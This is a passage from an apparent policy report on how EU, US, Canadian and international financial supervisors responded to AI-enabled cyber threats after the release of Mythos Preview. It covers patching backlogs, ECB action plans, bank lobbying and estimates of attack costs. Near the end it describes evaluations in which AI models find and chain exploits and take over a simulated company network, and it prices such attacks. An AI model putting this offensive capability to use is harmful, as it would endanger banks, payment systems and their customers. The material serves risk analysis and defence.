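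The report attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and says they imply nothing about how likely such events are. This is honest, since any number would have been a guess. But even with the rating of "severe", a supervisor cannot tell from the report whether to prepare for a crisis every five years or every fifty, or how much spending the danger justifies.

The ESRB is more confident that attackers will benefit before defenders do. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it and can tolerate failed attempts, while a bank has to keep its services running and wait for its suppliers. Cheaper attacks also draw in people who could not have carried one out before. Andrew Bailey's more reassuring letter to the Treasury Committee gives some reason for doubt, based on the models' mainly defensive use and high running costs. But both could change quickly as prices fall and more companies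 release capable models, so the ESRB's ordering still seems more likely.

The ESRB expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. In its report, it supports this only by saying that earlier technologies turned out that way. Anthropic gave a better reason in May when it said developers will use such models to catch flaws before releasing their software. In its warning, the ESRB says the benefits will arrive gradually "over the next few years" and calls the time until then a transition.

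In the same warning, the ESRB says that simultaneous failures could bring a "permanent increase" in systemic cyber risk. This is hard to reconcile with the danger being transitional. Perhaps the ESRB means that attacks will stay cheap permanently, and that banks will be safe only as long as they keep spending more on defence. A bank that hires temporary staff to clear a backlog needs to know whether the danger will pass, but the ESRB does not make this clear.

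The ESRB's practical requests are modest by comparison. It asks supervisors to account for the new models in their tests and expectations, and to make sure that boards commit to dealing with the risk and fund that work. It cites the European Central Bank's demand for action plans as an example. It also asks the EU to secure fair access to new models and build up its own expertise. The General Board promised to review the risk every quarter.

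### The December statement

In its latest review, the Board now considers cyber risk the most important systemic threat to the EU's financial system. The Board met on 26 November and published its conclusions on 3 December, according to debater.gr's *ESRB*, a Greek news report. Its chair, Christine Lagarde, who is also president of the European Central Bank, had already called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, as EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reported in November.

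Another Greek account, newmoney's *ESRB*, reports that the Board said the need to install fixes faster leads to frequent interruptions of service, which in June it had described as a possible risk for banks. The Board also asked institutions to invest in security without endangering the continuity of their services. This request restates the trade-off between speed and stability and leaves each bank to decide how to balance them.

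The Board also referred to serious thefts by cyberattack inside and outside the EU. It added that AI models have become so good at mathematics that the financial sector should prepare for today's encryption to weaken, a danger the June warning does not discuss. Banks use encryption to protect payments and to prove who is giving an instruction, so replacing it would mean changing many systems while staff are still working through the backlog of ordinary flaws.

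The Board also worried that a cyber crisis could coincide with a sharp fall in the value of American technology companies or with trouble over government debt. It took some comfort from the strong capital and profits of European banks and insurers. Capital would help a bank absorb the losses from an attack, but it wouldn't restore a failed payment system.

On the day the Board published its conclusions, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Action against those companies would address a problem that the ESRB's advice to banks cannot, because a bank can test and install a patch only after its supplier has written it.

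## The European Central Bank's letter to banks and the industry's requests

The ECB directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, so unlike the ESRB it can ask each bank what it is doing about the patching gap. It did so by letter on 7 July. ECB officials had been urging banks to patch faster since mid-May, and during those weeks the banks' lobby pressed the ECB for fewer inspections and more freedom to interrupt services.

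### Elderson's remarks and the May event

In *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint*, Elderson (2026) called Mythos Preview "a game-changer in cybersecurity" on 13 May, nine days before Anthropic published its figures. Euro-area banks did not have the model, but he told the ECB's newsletter that this did not excuse them from acting. He wanted them to search their systems with the AI tools they already had and to watch what banks with access were treating as urgent. He also told them to plan for severe disruptions to become more likely, including disruptions to other infrastructure they rely on.

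Elderson said that banks must now fix even minor flaws "right away", because Mythos could combine them into serious attacks. A bank that already finds more flaws than it can repair cannot follow this literally. If every flaw is urgent, its staff still have to choose which to fix first, but can no longer use severity grades to decide. He may have meant only that banks should stop leaving minor flaws to a slow repair cycle by default, which is more workable.

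Later in May he told the Financial Times that banks had to go from "andante" (walking pace) to "presto" (very fast), according to AskFuzz's *ECB summons banks over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* quotes him as saying that the ECB had been raising these issues with banks for years.

The ECB held an event for the industry on 26 May. Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told a member of the European Parliament in June that the event was meant to raise awareness, share good practices and discuss what banks should focus on. Elderson had already made his case on 13 May, so Anthropic's report probably did not prompt the event. Buch added that the ECB was encouraging banks to rehearse an AI-driven attack, using a scenario prepared under the EU's framework for coordinating responses to major cyber incidents.

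An unnamed American bank that had been testing Mythos was invited to brief euro-area banks on some of its findings, CPO Magazine reports.

According to CPO Magazine, the ECB also wanted small lenders to be as well prepared as large ones, and told banks to budget more for faster patching, training and modern defences. Small banks have less to spend on these. In the May interview, Elderson said the ECB was adapting its supervision to small, simple banks, including how often and how deeply it assesses them. This may save them some staff time but won't pay for new security engineers.

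### What the banks' association asked for

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which lobbies for large banks, met ECB officials online on 12 May. The officials offered to consider temporary relief from some supervisory work, and AFME welcomed the offer in a letter to the ECB on 26 May. AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026), a position paper from the same month, contains much the same requests as the letter.

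AFME wanted the ECB to cancel that year's questionnaire on IT risk and to delay on-site inspections and threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers to see how far they can get. It argued that all three take up the time of specialists whom banks need for repairs.

It also wanted supervisors to tolerate more downtime. Suppose a bank takes its payment system offline for two hours once a month to install patches. A patch that just misses a session waits about four weeks. If the bank switches to one hour every week, the longest wait falls to a week, but planned downtime doubles, so a supervisor who looks only at availability would think the bank was getting worse.

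AFME asked the ECB to tell banks about any such leniency privately, because a public announcement could undermine confidence in the financial system. The request is understandable, but customers would then face more interruptions without knowing that the supervisor had agreed to them.

AFME also wanted banks to be free to patch a flaw before telling anyone, even a regulator, and wanted supervisors to ask for totals instead of details. It opposed a duty under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, to notify customers at the same time as regulators. Its stronger argument is that details of an unpatched flaw can leak from a regulator as well as from a bank, but a regulator that hears about a flaw early can find out whether other banks have it too. Its argument that frequent notices would erode public confidence is weaker, since customers may need to protect themselves.

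Finally, AFME wanted the ECB to put pressure on the companies and public bodies that banks depend on, including technology suppliers, payment and settlement systems, and, through other regulators, power and telecoms companies. AFME also asked for more assurance that the ECB's own systems were secure, because regulators hold a lot of sensitive information about banks.

### The letter of 7 July

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked the chief executives of the banks that the ECB directly supervises to submit an action plan by 31 October. *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the letter went to 110 banks. They include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

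Buch did not mention Mythos or Anthropic's figures. She called the change "a long-term shift in the threat landscape rather than a temporary phenomenon" and said the risk was not tied to any single tool. A bank's plan therefore can't end with repairing the flaws that one model found.

Each plan had to set out concrete measures, with the resources, the people responsible and the dates. Buch wanted the plans to cover the following areas, the last two of which could take longer.

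- Banks should identify their technology, including open-source components, and protect whatever faces the internet first. Cloud systems and internal systems can follow.
- They should prepare to install patches more often and in larger numbers, with enough staff and with procedures that let urgent fixes through quickly without making systems unstable.
- They should watch logs and network traffic more closely, and may use AI tools for defence if people oversee them.
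- They should check that suppliers are ready to patch faster, and reflect this in their contracts.
- They should replace technology that its makers no longer support or, where they can't, put extra protection around it.
- They should improve and rehearse recovery, including from very fast attacks, from zero-days that affect many systems at once and from the loss of a cloud service.

This is more realistic than Elderson's remark about minor flaws, because Buch accepted that banks must put some repairs ahead of others. But like the British authorities in May, she set no deadline for patching. She asked boards to review their risk tolerance and include limits that reflect more frequent patching. She also suggested that banks consider whether the new threats should affect their lending policies.

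Buch also told banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in the ECB's 2024 test of how banks would cope with a cyberattack. For some banks this may be the hardest instruction to follow, since a weakness that remains after several inspections is probably difficult or expensive to fix.

The letter relied on an existing law, DORA, which requires financial firms to have a board-approved framework for detecting cyber threats and responding to incidents, as Linklaters (2026) explains. Buch offered the detailed steps only "for consideration", so a bank can choose others that suit its systems better. The bank still has to produce a plan and defend it to the ECB team that supervises it.

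The ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* ("The ECB calls on banks to strengthen their cyber resilience", 2026). It could, however, compare the plans and step in where it found gaps. InfoCom also reports that Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England thought the ECB's warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach based on sharing knowledge. The ECB's public deadline is firmer than anything the British authorities had set, but it was for a plan, and a good plan doesn't guarantee that a bank will patch quickly.

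### What the ECB granted

| AFME's request in May | The ECB's answer in July |
|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 IT risk questionnaire | Moved the deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Delay on-site inspections | Would consider changes case by case |
| Delay penetration tests | Did not mention them, but would consider changes to "other supervisory activities" |
| Tolerate more downtime | Made no public promise, but asked boards to review their own limits |
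| Ask only for totals when requesting information on flaws | Made no promise, but asked for a plan and not for a list of flaws |
| Let banks patch before they tell a regulator | Did not address this, and said DORA's requirements remained valid |
| Press suppliers and other infrastructure owners | Told banks to check their suppliers and reminded them that they remain accountable |

The only definite relief every bank got was a five-month delay to the questionnaire. Buch also said supervisors might let a bank postpone work on their earlier recommendations if that work occupied the same technology staff and had little to do with the new threats. AFME had not listed this among its requests. For a bank with many such recommendations, postponement could free more people than the questionnaire delay.

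The lack of a promise to tolerate more downtime is harder to interpret. AFME had asked the ECB to communicate any leniency privately, so supervisors may have told individual banks that they would accept more interruptions. If they didn't, bank managers have good reason to be cautious, because the ECB wants both faster patching and stable systems, and they can't be sure whether it will fault them for slow patching or for outages.

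The ECB could not fully grant AFME's last two requests, because only the EU's legislators can change the reporting duties in DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act. AFME was also approaching other policymakers about them.

### Does supervision slow repairs?

AFME's main argument is plausible, because the person who can explain a bank's network to an inspector is often the person who can repair it. But AFME gave no figures for the hours involved. In a hypothetical example, a bank has 25 security engineers who together repair 100 flaws a week, and an inspection occupies five of them for six weeks. The bank makes 20 fewer repairs a week, or 120 in total. If it has thousands of open flaws, those 120 repairs would help but would not determine whether the bank is safe. An inspector who finds one forgotten server exposed to the internet may improve the bank's security more than those repairs would.

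The lost repairs matter more when several demands arrive together. A bank that has to answer a questionnaire, host inspectors and take part in a penetration test in the same autumn could have much of its team occupied just as its suppliers release more patches than usual. Elderson partly accepted a similar complaint in May, when an interviewer told him that banks found inspections and reviews lengthy and poorly focused on their own risks. He said "some of it is fair" and described plans for shorter reports and no duplicate requests for information.

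The case for delaying a questionnaire is stronger than the case for delaying a penetration test, because a questionnaire mostly collects what the bank already knows, while a penetration test can show whether an attacker could combine minor flaws to reach the payment system. Buch told the European Parliament that inspections and penetration tests had helped the ECB identify weaknesses. Many weaknesses remain. Walker reports that nearly three-quarters of lenders got poor scores in the ECB's latest annual review.

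The ECB also added to the banks' work by requiring them to write an action plan between July and October. The plan had to cover nearly every part of their technology, and the banks probably needed the same specialists to help write it. Some of this work was useful in itself, because a bank has to find its exposed systems before it can protect them. The material the ECB has published doesn't show whether banks had more time for repairs overall.

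Any relief from inspections looks temporary. On 19 November the ECB published its priorities for 2027 to 2029, which include inspections on cybersecurity, penetration tests under DORA and checks on how far banks depend on cloud providers, according to ANSA's *Bce, fra le priorità la preparazione delle banche a minacce cyber*. ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026) describes the priorities as similar to the previous year's. Continuing inspections is consistent with Buch's view of the threat, because if the shift is permanent, the ECB cannot suspend them until it passes.

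AFME's request on downtime also gained new support in November, when The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reported that technology experts blamed outages affecting banking applications on attempts to patch new flaws quickly. The article doesn't name the experts or the banks. If the experts are right, faster patching was already interrupting services, and supervisors will have to decide how much interruption to accept.

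### The plans so far

In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, the ECB said it was "now assessing" the plans and intended to identify areas for improvement and share good practices with the industry. It did not say how many banks had met the deadline or what they had promised.

Buch mentioned the plans again at a hearing in the European Parliament on 1 December. According to Politis' *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek-language news report from Cyprus, she said cyberattacks had become much more numerous and more intense over the past year. The report gives no results from the comparison.

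The comparison could be very useful if the ECB publishes enough of it. Some of the American banks whose European units had to submit plans had been using Mythos since the spring, while most euro-area banks did not have it. If the two groups chose different priorities, the banks without Mythos could learn something about which flaws matter most. The most useful figure would be how long each bank takes to install an urgent patch. The ECB wants banks to patch faster, but Buch did not explicitly ask for this figure, so the ECB may not be able to compare banks on it.

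Collecting the plans also creates a risk, because together they describe the weak points of the euro area's largest banks. The Paypers reported that on 22 October, nine days before the deadline, the European Commission detected what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated" campaign against its systems. The Commission is separate from the ECB, which the report does not mention, but the incident makes AFME's request for assurance about the ECB's systems look reasonable.

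### Suppliers that patch slowly

Buch's letter left banks "fully accountable" for services they buy from outside. This gives a bank a reason to choose its suppliers carefully and to write patching deadlines into its contracts. Accountability works less well when the supplier is much larger than the bank and sells to thousands of other customers, and it doesn't work at all for an open-source library, whose volunteer maintainers have no contract with the bank.

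About one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers, according to ECB figures reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). At the December hearing, Buch said that about 40% of the operational disruptions banks report under DORA have some connection with a provider, which may be a broader group than incidents that began at one. Neither figure shows how many of the incidents involved a late patch.

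The ECB also sees advantages in large providers. It noted in November that they often have privileged access to the most capable AI models and know how to use them, so a bank that moves its systems to one may be better defended. But most of these companies are based outside the EU, which makes banks dependent on firms that European authorities find harder to influence. The ECB wanted banks, technology companies and authorities to work together, and advised that customers keep enough cash in case an attack hits their bank.

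The call for authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies, which Clancy reported on 3 December, goes further than cooperation. It is close to AFME's request in May that the ECB use its influence over important suppliers. The EU could start from DORA, under which the three European supervisory authorities oversee technology providers they have designated as critical to finance. The authorities said in the summer that this oversight would increasingly address the risks from frontier AI, Cyprus Mail reported. They could ask these providers how quickly they fix serious flaws, then publish the answers. This would especially help small banks, which have little chance of getting that information themselves.

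## United States and Canadian supervisors

The American government was quicker than the ECB to raise the alarm. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest American banks about it in person. Much of what American supervisors have done since has also been in private, and they have not publicly asked banks for anything like the action plans the ECB demanded in July.

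### The meeting of 7 April

Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, met bank CEOs at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. According to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two men wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

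Two officials have confirmed the meeting on the record. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, told Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said they had discussed Mythos and what it meant for cybersecurity.

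The guest list is known only from unnamed sources. OODA Loop, summarising Bloomberg's report, lists the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was the only head of a major bank who could not attend. He probably needed the warning least, because his bank was already one of Anthropic's launch partners.

The executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an industry group, so the meeting took less arranging than news reports suggested by calling it urgent. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting was "undoubtedly" a result of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government about the model. That is likely, given the timing, but it is the firm's inference. Neither Bessent nor Powell has published what they asked the banks to do.

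### The Federal Reserve's public statements

Bowman spoke about Mythos at a Treasury roundtable on 27 April, and the Fed published the speech on 1 May. The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) lists banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms and regulators among the roundtable's participants, a much wider group than on 7 April.

Bowman (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that Mythos could help firms repair their own flaws or help attackers exploit them. She called the 7 April meeting "extremely beneficial". On banks' concern about access to the model, she said regulators would keep telling the institutions they supervise about important developments and risks. She didn't say how, and she didn't ask banks to patch faster.

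Most of Bowman's speech was about making it easier for banks to adopt AI. Ten days earlier, the Fed and two other federal supervisors had amended their guidance on the models banks use, so that it no longer covered generative AI or AI agents. Bowman also said the Fed was concentrating on "material financial risk", meaning the problems that cause banks to fail. Slow patching is hard to judge by that standard. It causes a bank almost no losses until an attacker uses one of the open flaws, so an examiner could reasonably treat it as minor before then.

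In July, Bowman said that what works for large institutions with complex AI is not appropriate for smaller ones, according to *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) from ICBA, which represents small American banks. Tailoring rules to bank size makes sense for AI that a bank chooses to use, but less sense for patching, because a small bank that runs the same program as a large one has the same flaw.

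The Fed was blunter in a report to Congress on 4 September. According to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits*, the Fed warned that frontier models can reportedly find unknown flaws, devise exploits and chain several flaws into attacks at machine speed. It also acknowledged that its inspector general had rated its information security programme "not effective" in 2025. Later technical assessments traced the weaknesses mainly to governance. The rating gives American banks the same reason to worry about the Fed's systems that AFME had raised about the ECB's in May.

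### The Comptroller's reports and bulletins

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about 1,000 institutions, and the banks it supervises hold 67% of all American bank assets. Its *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026), published in May, warned that AI allows attackers to find and exploit flaws rapidly, and recommended "timely patch management" and stronger login checks. It did not name Mythos or define "timely", and it noted that it sets no policy.

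The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), sent to Congress in June, says that the agency's supervisors found problems with patching and with systems near the end of their makers' support. It warns that putting off updates can create "unwarranted risks", but doesn't say how many banks had these problems or how serious they were. Nothing on its list of OCC cybersecurity guidance since 2014 deals with frontier AI.

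In late May, the trade press noted that no US financial regulator had issued guidance comparable to Europe's. This still seems to be true of the federal bank supervisors. The OCC's list of bulletins up to 13 November, which includes many issued jointly with the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has no title on AI-driven attacks or the speed of patching. American supervisors have described the danger but, unlike the British authorities on 15 May, have not given banks a set of measures to deal with it.

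Some of the bulletins could still affect patching. On 21 September the OCC issued one on the procedures its examiners use to assess banks' cybersecurity. On 11 September it had proposed new guidance on how banks manage the risks from outside suppliers, and in November it gave the industry more time to comment. The final guidance could matter more to small banks than advice on patching their own code, because they buy most of their software.

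### The November framework

On 4 November the OCC published a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and AI agents, which the April guidance had left out. The OCC calls these technologies "Super Intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence.

The OCC groups the 16 components of its framework under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. An examiner might look at what a bank allows an AI system to do, who is responsible for it, and whether staff can stop it and reverse its mistakes. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk, ranging from systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data to systems that act largely on their own and could affect customers or money.

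The tiers depend on the harm a system could do, not on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, reported in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to it, so banks have reason to read it. A separate article in the National Law Review advises banks to review their contracts with suppliers, because a supplier may add AI agents to a product that a bank already uses.

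The framework has little direct bearing on the patching gap because it covers the AI that banks use, not flaws in the rest of their software. Under the framework, an examiner would have nothing to review at a bank that uses no AI, even if that bank were months behind on its patches.

The OCC's tiers could matter indirectly if banks use AI to repair flaws. If a bank's agent writes patches and installs them in the payment system without human approval, an examiner would probably put it in or near the highest tier, because it acts alone and can interrupt customers' payments. The examiner would then expect strict limits and thorough testing. Requiring an engineer to approve each patch lowers the risk but slows the repairs. The OCC therefore gives banks a reason to be careful with the kind of automation that the British authorities encouraged in May. That caution is justified, since an agent with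 that much access would also be a valuable target for attackers.

### Canada's warning

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), addressed patching directly in a warning to banks and insurers. According to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, OSFI emailed the warning on 29 April, and Reuters later obtained it through an access-to-information request. The warning became news in July, but OSFI sent it more than three weeks before Anthropic published its May figures, so it was not a response to them.

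The email went to the firms' heads of technology, information security and risk. OSFI wrote that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" leave much less time to deal with risks effectively, according to Reuters text reproduced by GDN Online. Reuters received a partly redacted copy, but OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin on its website dated April, also names the model and gives detailed advice. Its wording is so close to the email's that the two are probably versions of the same document.

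In the bulletin, OSFI suggests that banks test and install suppliers' patches faster, more often and in larger numbers. It also suggests that they keep an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind their critical operations and restrict access to systems they can't patch immediately. OSFI warns that attackers could hit several institutions at nearly the same time if those institutions all rely on periodic scans and fixed patching cycles.

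OSFI also recognised that frequent patching can cause outages, a point the Bank of England and the ESRB made in July. OSFI advised banks to simplify how they test and approve changes, rehearse recovery under realistic conditions, and watch whether their suppliers are coping with the extra patching.

OSFI's bulletin set no deadline and did not ask for a plan. It presented nearly all of its advice as measures that institutions "can consider". OSFI does expect banks to make sure their governance arrangements can deal with new threats, but that expectation comes from existing guidelines. A Canadian bank could therefore decide that its current patching was adequate and owe OSFI no written explanation unless a supervisor asked for one.

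After Reuters sent OSFI questions in July, the regulator published a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. It is closer to the OCC's framework than the first, since much of it concerns banks' own AI, though OSFI also encourages banks to use AI for defence. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault points out in *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* that the bulletin doesn't name a particular model.

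It is unclear whether any Canadian bank has access to Mythos. The Canadian government has said that it does, but none of the banks that Reuters asked would say whether they do. Bruce Ross, who heads AI at Royal Bank of Canada, said in June that his bank was building its own AI defences.

### Private questions in October

Reuters reported on 13 October 2026 that three top US regulators, including the Fed, were privately asking banks more questions about their use of advanced AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

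These questions are close to the subject of the framework the OCC published three weeks later, which makes the report more believable despite its unnamed sources. Only the question about cyber defence has much to do with patching. Sources also told the same reporters that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. That is one person's fear, but it may help explain why European supervisors focused so much on recovery.

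### What outsiders can check

| Action | Whom it reached | What it asked for | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury meeting, 7 April | Heads of the largest American banks | Precautions, according to unnamed people | That it happened, and its general subject |
| OSFI's email, 29 April | Technology, security and risk chiefs at Canadian banks and insurers | Faster patching and other measures to consider | The advice, but not what banks did about it |
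| ECB letter, 7 July | Chief executives of the banks it directly supervises | An action plan by 31 October | The letter, but not the plans |
| OCC examinations | Every bank the OCC supervises | Repairs to the weaknesses examiners find | Formal penalties and orders, but not most findings |

Officials can arrange a private meeting quickly and discuss unrepaired flaws without making them public. Bessent and Powell spoke to the banks on the day of the launch, three months before the ECB sent its letter. But a private meeting helps only those who attend. The OCC supervises 695 banks with less than $1 billion in assets each, and the heads of those banks were not at the Treasury meeting on 7 April.

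When supervisors publish a demand, it reaches small banks and suppliers at the same time as large banks, and directors can use it to ask awkward questions. It also gives banks a better idea of what their supervisor will consider adequate. Thomas Vartanian of the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center told Kutler and Weldon that without a published demand, banks will have to work out whether they need Mythos or something similar just to show the level of care the law requires.

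When OCC examiners find a serious weakness in a private examination, they can require the bank to correct it and then check that it has. American supervisors can also examine the technology companies that serve banks, and client banks can see the results. Supervisors may therefore be pressing American banks to patch faster, even though they have published no guidance.

The OCC carries out a full examination of a bank only every 12 to 18 months. A bank last examined in March 2026, just before Mythos appeared, might not have another full examination until September 2027. Examiners monitor banks in between and can return early, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

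Supervisors have good reasons for keeping the details secret. In July, the three federal supervisors promised in the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) to look for ways to collect and store less of banks' most sensitive data. They also promised to tell affected banks about a serious breach within 72 hours.

The OCC could publish aggregate figures without naming any bank, such as how many banks have an unresolved finding about patching and the median time banks take to install a critical patch. The ECB already publishes some figures of this kind, including the share of its banks with cyber and technology weaknesses. An attacker would learn little from similar American figures, and the public could see whether the warnings since April have led banks to patch faster.

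## International bodies on the cost of attacks and the risk to the system

Examiners who visit banks one at a time can find slow patching at each, but they learn less about what would happen if attackers hit many at once. International bodies worked on that question through the spring and summer of 2026. Economists at two of them also tried to work out how an attack could spread and how much it would cost the attacker.

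### How an attack could become a financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) discussed Mythos Preview in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) on 7 May, two weeks before Anthropic published its figures. Like the ESRB two months later, the IMF argued that AI makes attackers more likely to hit many banks at once through technology the banks share. It thought extreme losses could then "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets".

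A bank has a funding strain when it struggles to find the cash it owes today, and a solvency problem when its assets are worth less than its debts. A funding strain can turn into a solvency problem, even at a bank that nobody attacked.

The IMF puts no numbers on this, so here is an invented example. Two banks each have $100 billion in assets and owe $94 billion, which leaves each with $6 billion of capital to absorb losses. An attack stops the first bank's payments for three days, and frightened customers and lenders then withdraw $10 billion. The bank has $4 billion in cash and has to raise the rest by quickly selling bonds for 5% less than they were worth, which loses it about $300 million. The second bank holds $40 billion of the same bonds. If it has to value them at the new price, it loses $2 billion, a third of its capital, and its lenders start to worry.

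The 5% figure is the weak point in this example. One bank selling $6 billion of government bonds would barely move the price in a large market, but ten banks selling in the same week might. The IMF's chain of events therefore depends heavily on several banks failing together. A central bank can interrupt the chain by lending cash against the bonds, as long as the systems for doing so still work.

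In June, the IMF paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) gave two examples of technical problems that spilled into core markets. One was a February 2025 outage at TARGET, the euro area's central payment services, and the other was a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's system for large payments. These examples are evidence that a broken system can disrupt markets, but not that the disruption can then lead to funding and solvency problems.

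Adrian and colleagues think the main danger is that AI lets attackers use familiar methods faster and against more targets. They want banks to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit how far an intruder can go, for example by dividing up their networks. They cite figures from CrowdStrike, which sells defences against such attacks. In 2025, intruders took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they broke into to others, 65% faster than the year before.

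In May the IMF said two things were limiting the danger, and it expected both to weaken quickly. One was that few people had access to the best models. The release of Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model that JPMorgan tested, has already weakened this protection.

The other was that specialised financial software, whose code outsiders can't read, is harder to attack than open-source software. Adrian and colleagues partly agree but warn that the models can find flaws in old and specialised programs written in languages few attackers know. The protection probably lasts only until attackers get a copy of the code. Specialised software also has a drawback in poorer countries, where banks often buy custom-built programs from small suppliers that are slow to patch them.

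### What an attack costs

The most detailed estimate of what attackers would pay comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. Its July paper *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of a full attack with Mythos Preview at $5,000 to $10,000, assuming the attack would use about 100 million tokens.

The prices behind the estimate aren't stated, but it matches Anthropic's list price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost $5,000 if a quarter of them are output ($1,875 for input and $3,125 for output) and $10,000 if three-quarters are output ($625 for input and $9,375 for output).

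Output may actually be less than a quarter of the total, because a model attacking a network has to keep rereading logs, code and its own earlier steps. At 5% output, the same attack would cost $3,000, so the estimate could be somewhat high for a single attempt.

A successful attack could cost more than the estimate, because some attempts fail. If one attempt in five worked, each success would cost $25,000 to $50,000 on average. Criminals would also have to steal access to Mythos Preview. Other models are easier to get and much cheaper to run.

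| Model | Cost of 100 million tokens | Result in the simulated company attack that Aldasoro and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | Took over the whole network in some attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | About a fifth as much | Took over the whole network in some attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 | About a fifth as much | None given |
| Cheaper models such as Grok and DeepSeek | As little as $50–$100 | None given |

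The last row gives only the price of the tokens, so $50 spent on a cheap model that gets stuck halfway through is not the price of a completed attack. GPT-5.5 is more worrying because it did as well as Mythos Preview for perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 an attempt.

Lower costs mostly affect which targets criminals choose. A criminal who could steal $1 million breaks even on $10,000 attempts if one in 100 succeeds. At $100 an attempt, one success in 10,000 is enough, so small banks that were not worth attacking before become worthwhile targets. This weakens Andrew Bailey's reassurance in July that running costs could hold back poorer attackers, and a gang that can't raise $10,000 was probably never a serious threat to a bank.

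Defenders pay the same prices as attackers, but Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. At Mythos Preview's prices, a thorough search of ten million lines of a bank's code could plausibly cost $875,000, the same as 90 to 175 attacks would cost. They conclude that cheaper tools can favour attackers even if both sides adopt them at the same speed.

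The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because once a bank repairs a flaw, no future attacker can use it. The bank also has its own source code and the right to test its systems openly. But it has to search for flaws again when the code changes or a better model appears.

### What the simulated attacks can show

The evidence that a model can carry out such an attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In one set of tests, the institute gives models 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Testers plant a flaw in a piece of software, and the model has to find and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

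The difference of 2.8 percentage points between those two scores is too small to matter. If the four levels are of equal size, each has about 24 tasks, so the difference is less than one task. It matters more to banks that a second company matched Mythos Preview within weeks, when the argument over who should have access to it had barely begun.

The other test is closer to a real break-in. The model has to complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, including stealing login details from a browser, exploiting a web application and finally taking over the whole network. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The cost estimate uses the same token figure, so $5,000 to $10,000 is best read as the price of one full-length attempt at this simulation. An attack on a large bank could cost far more.

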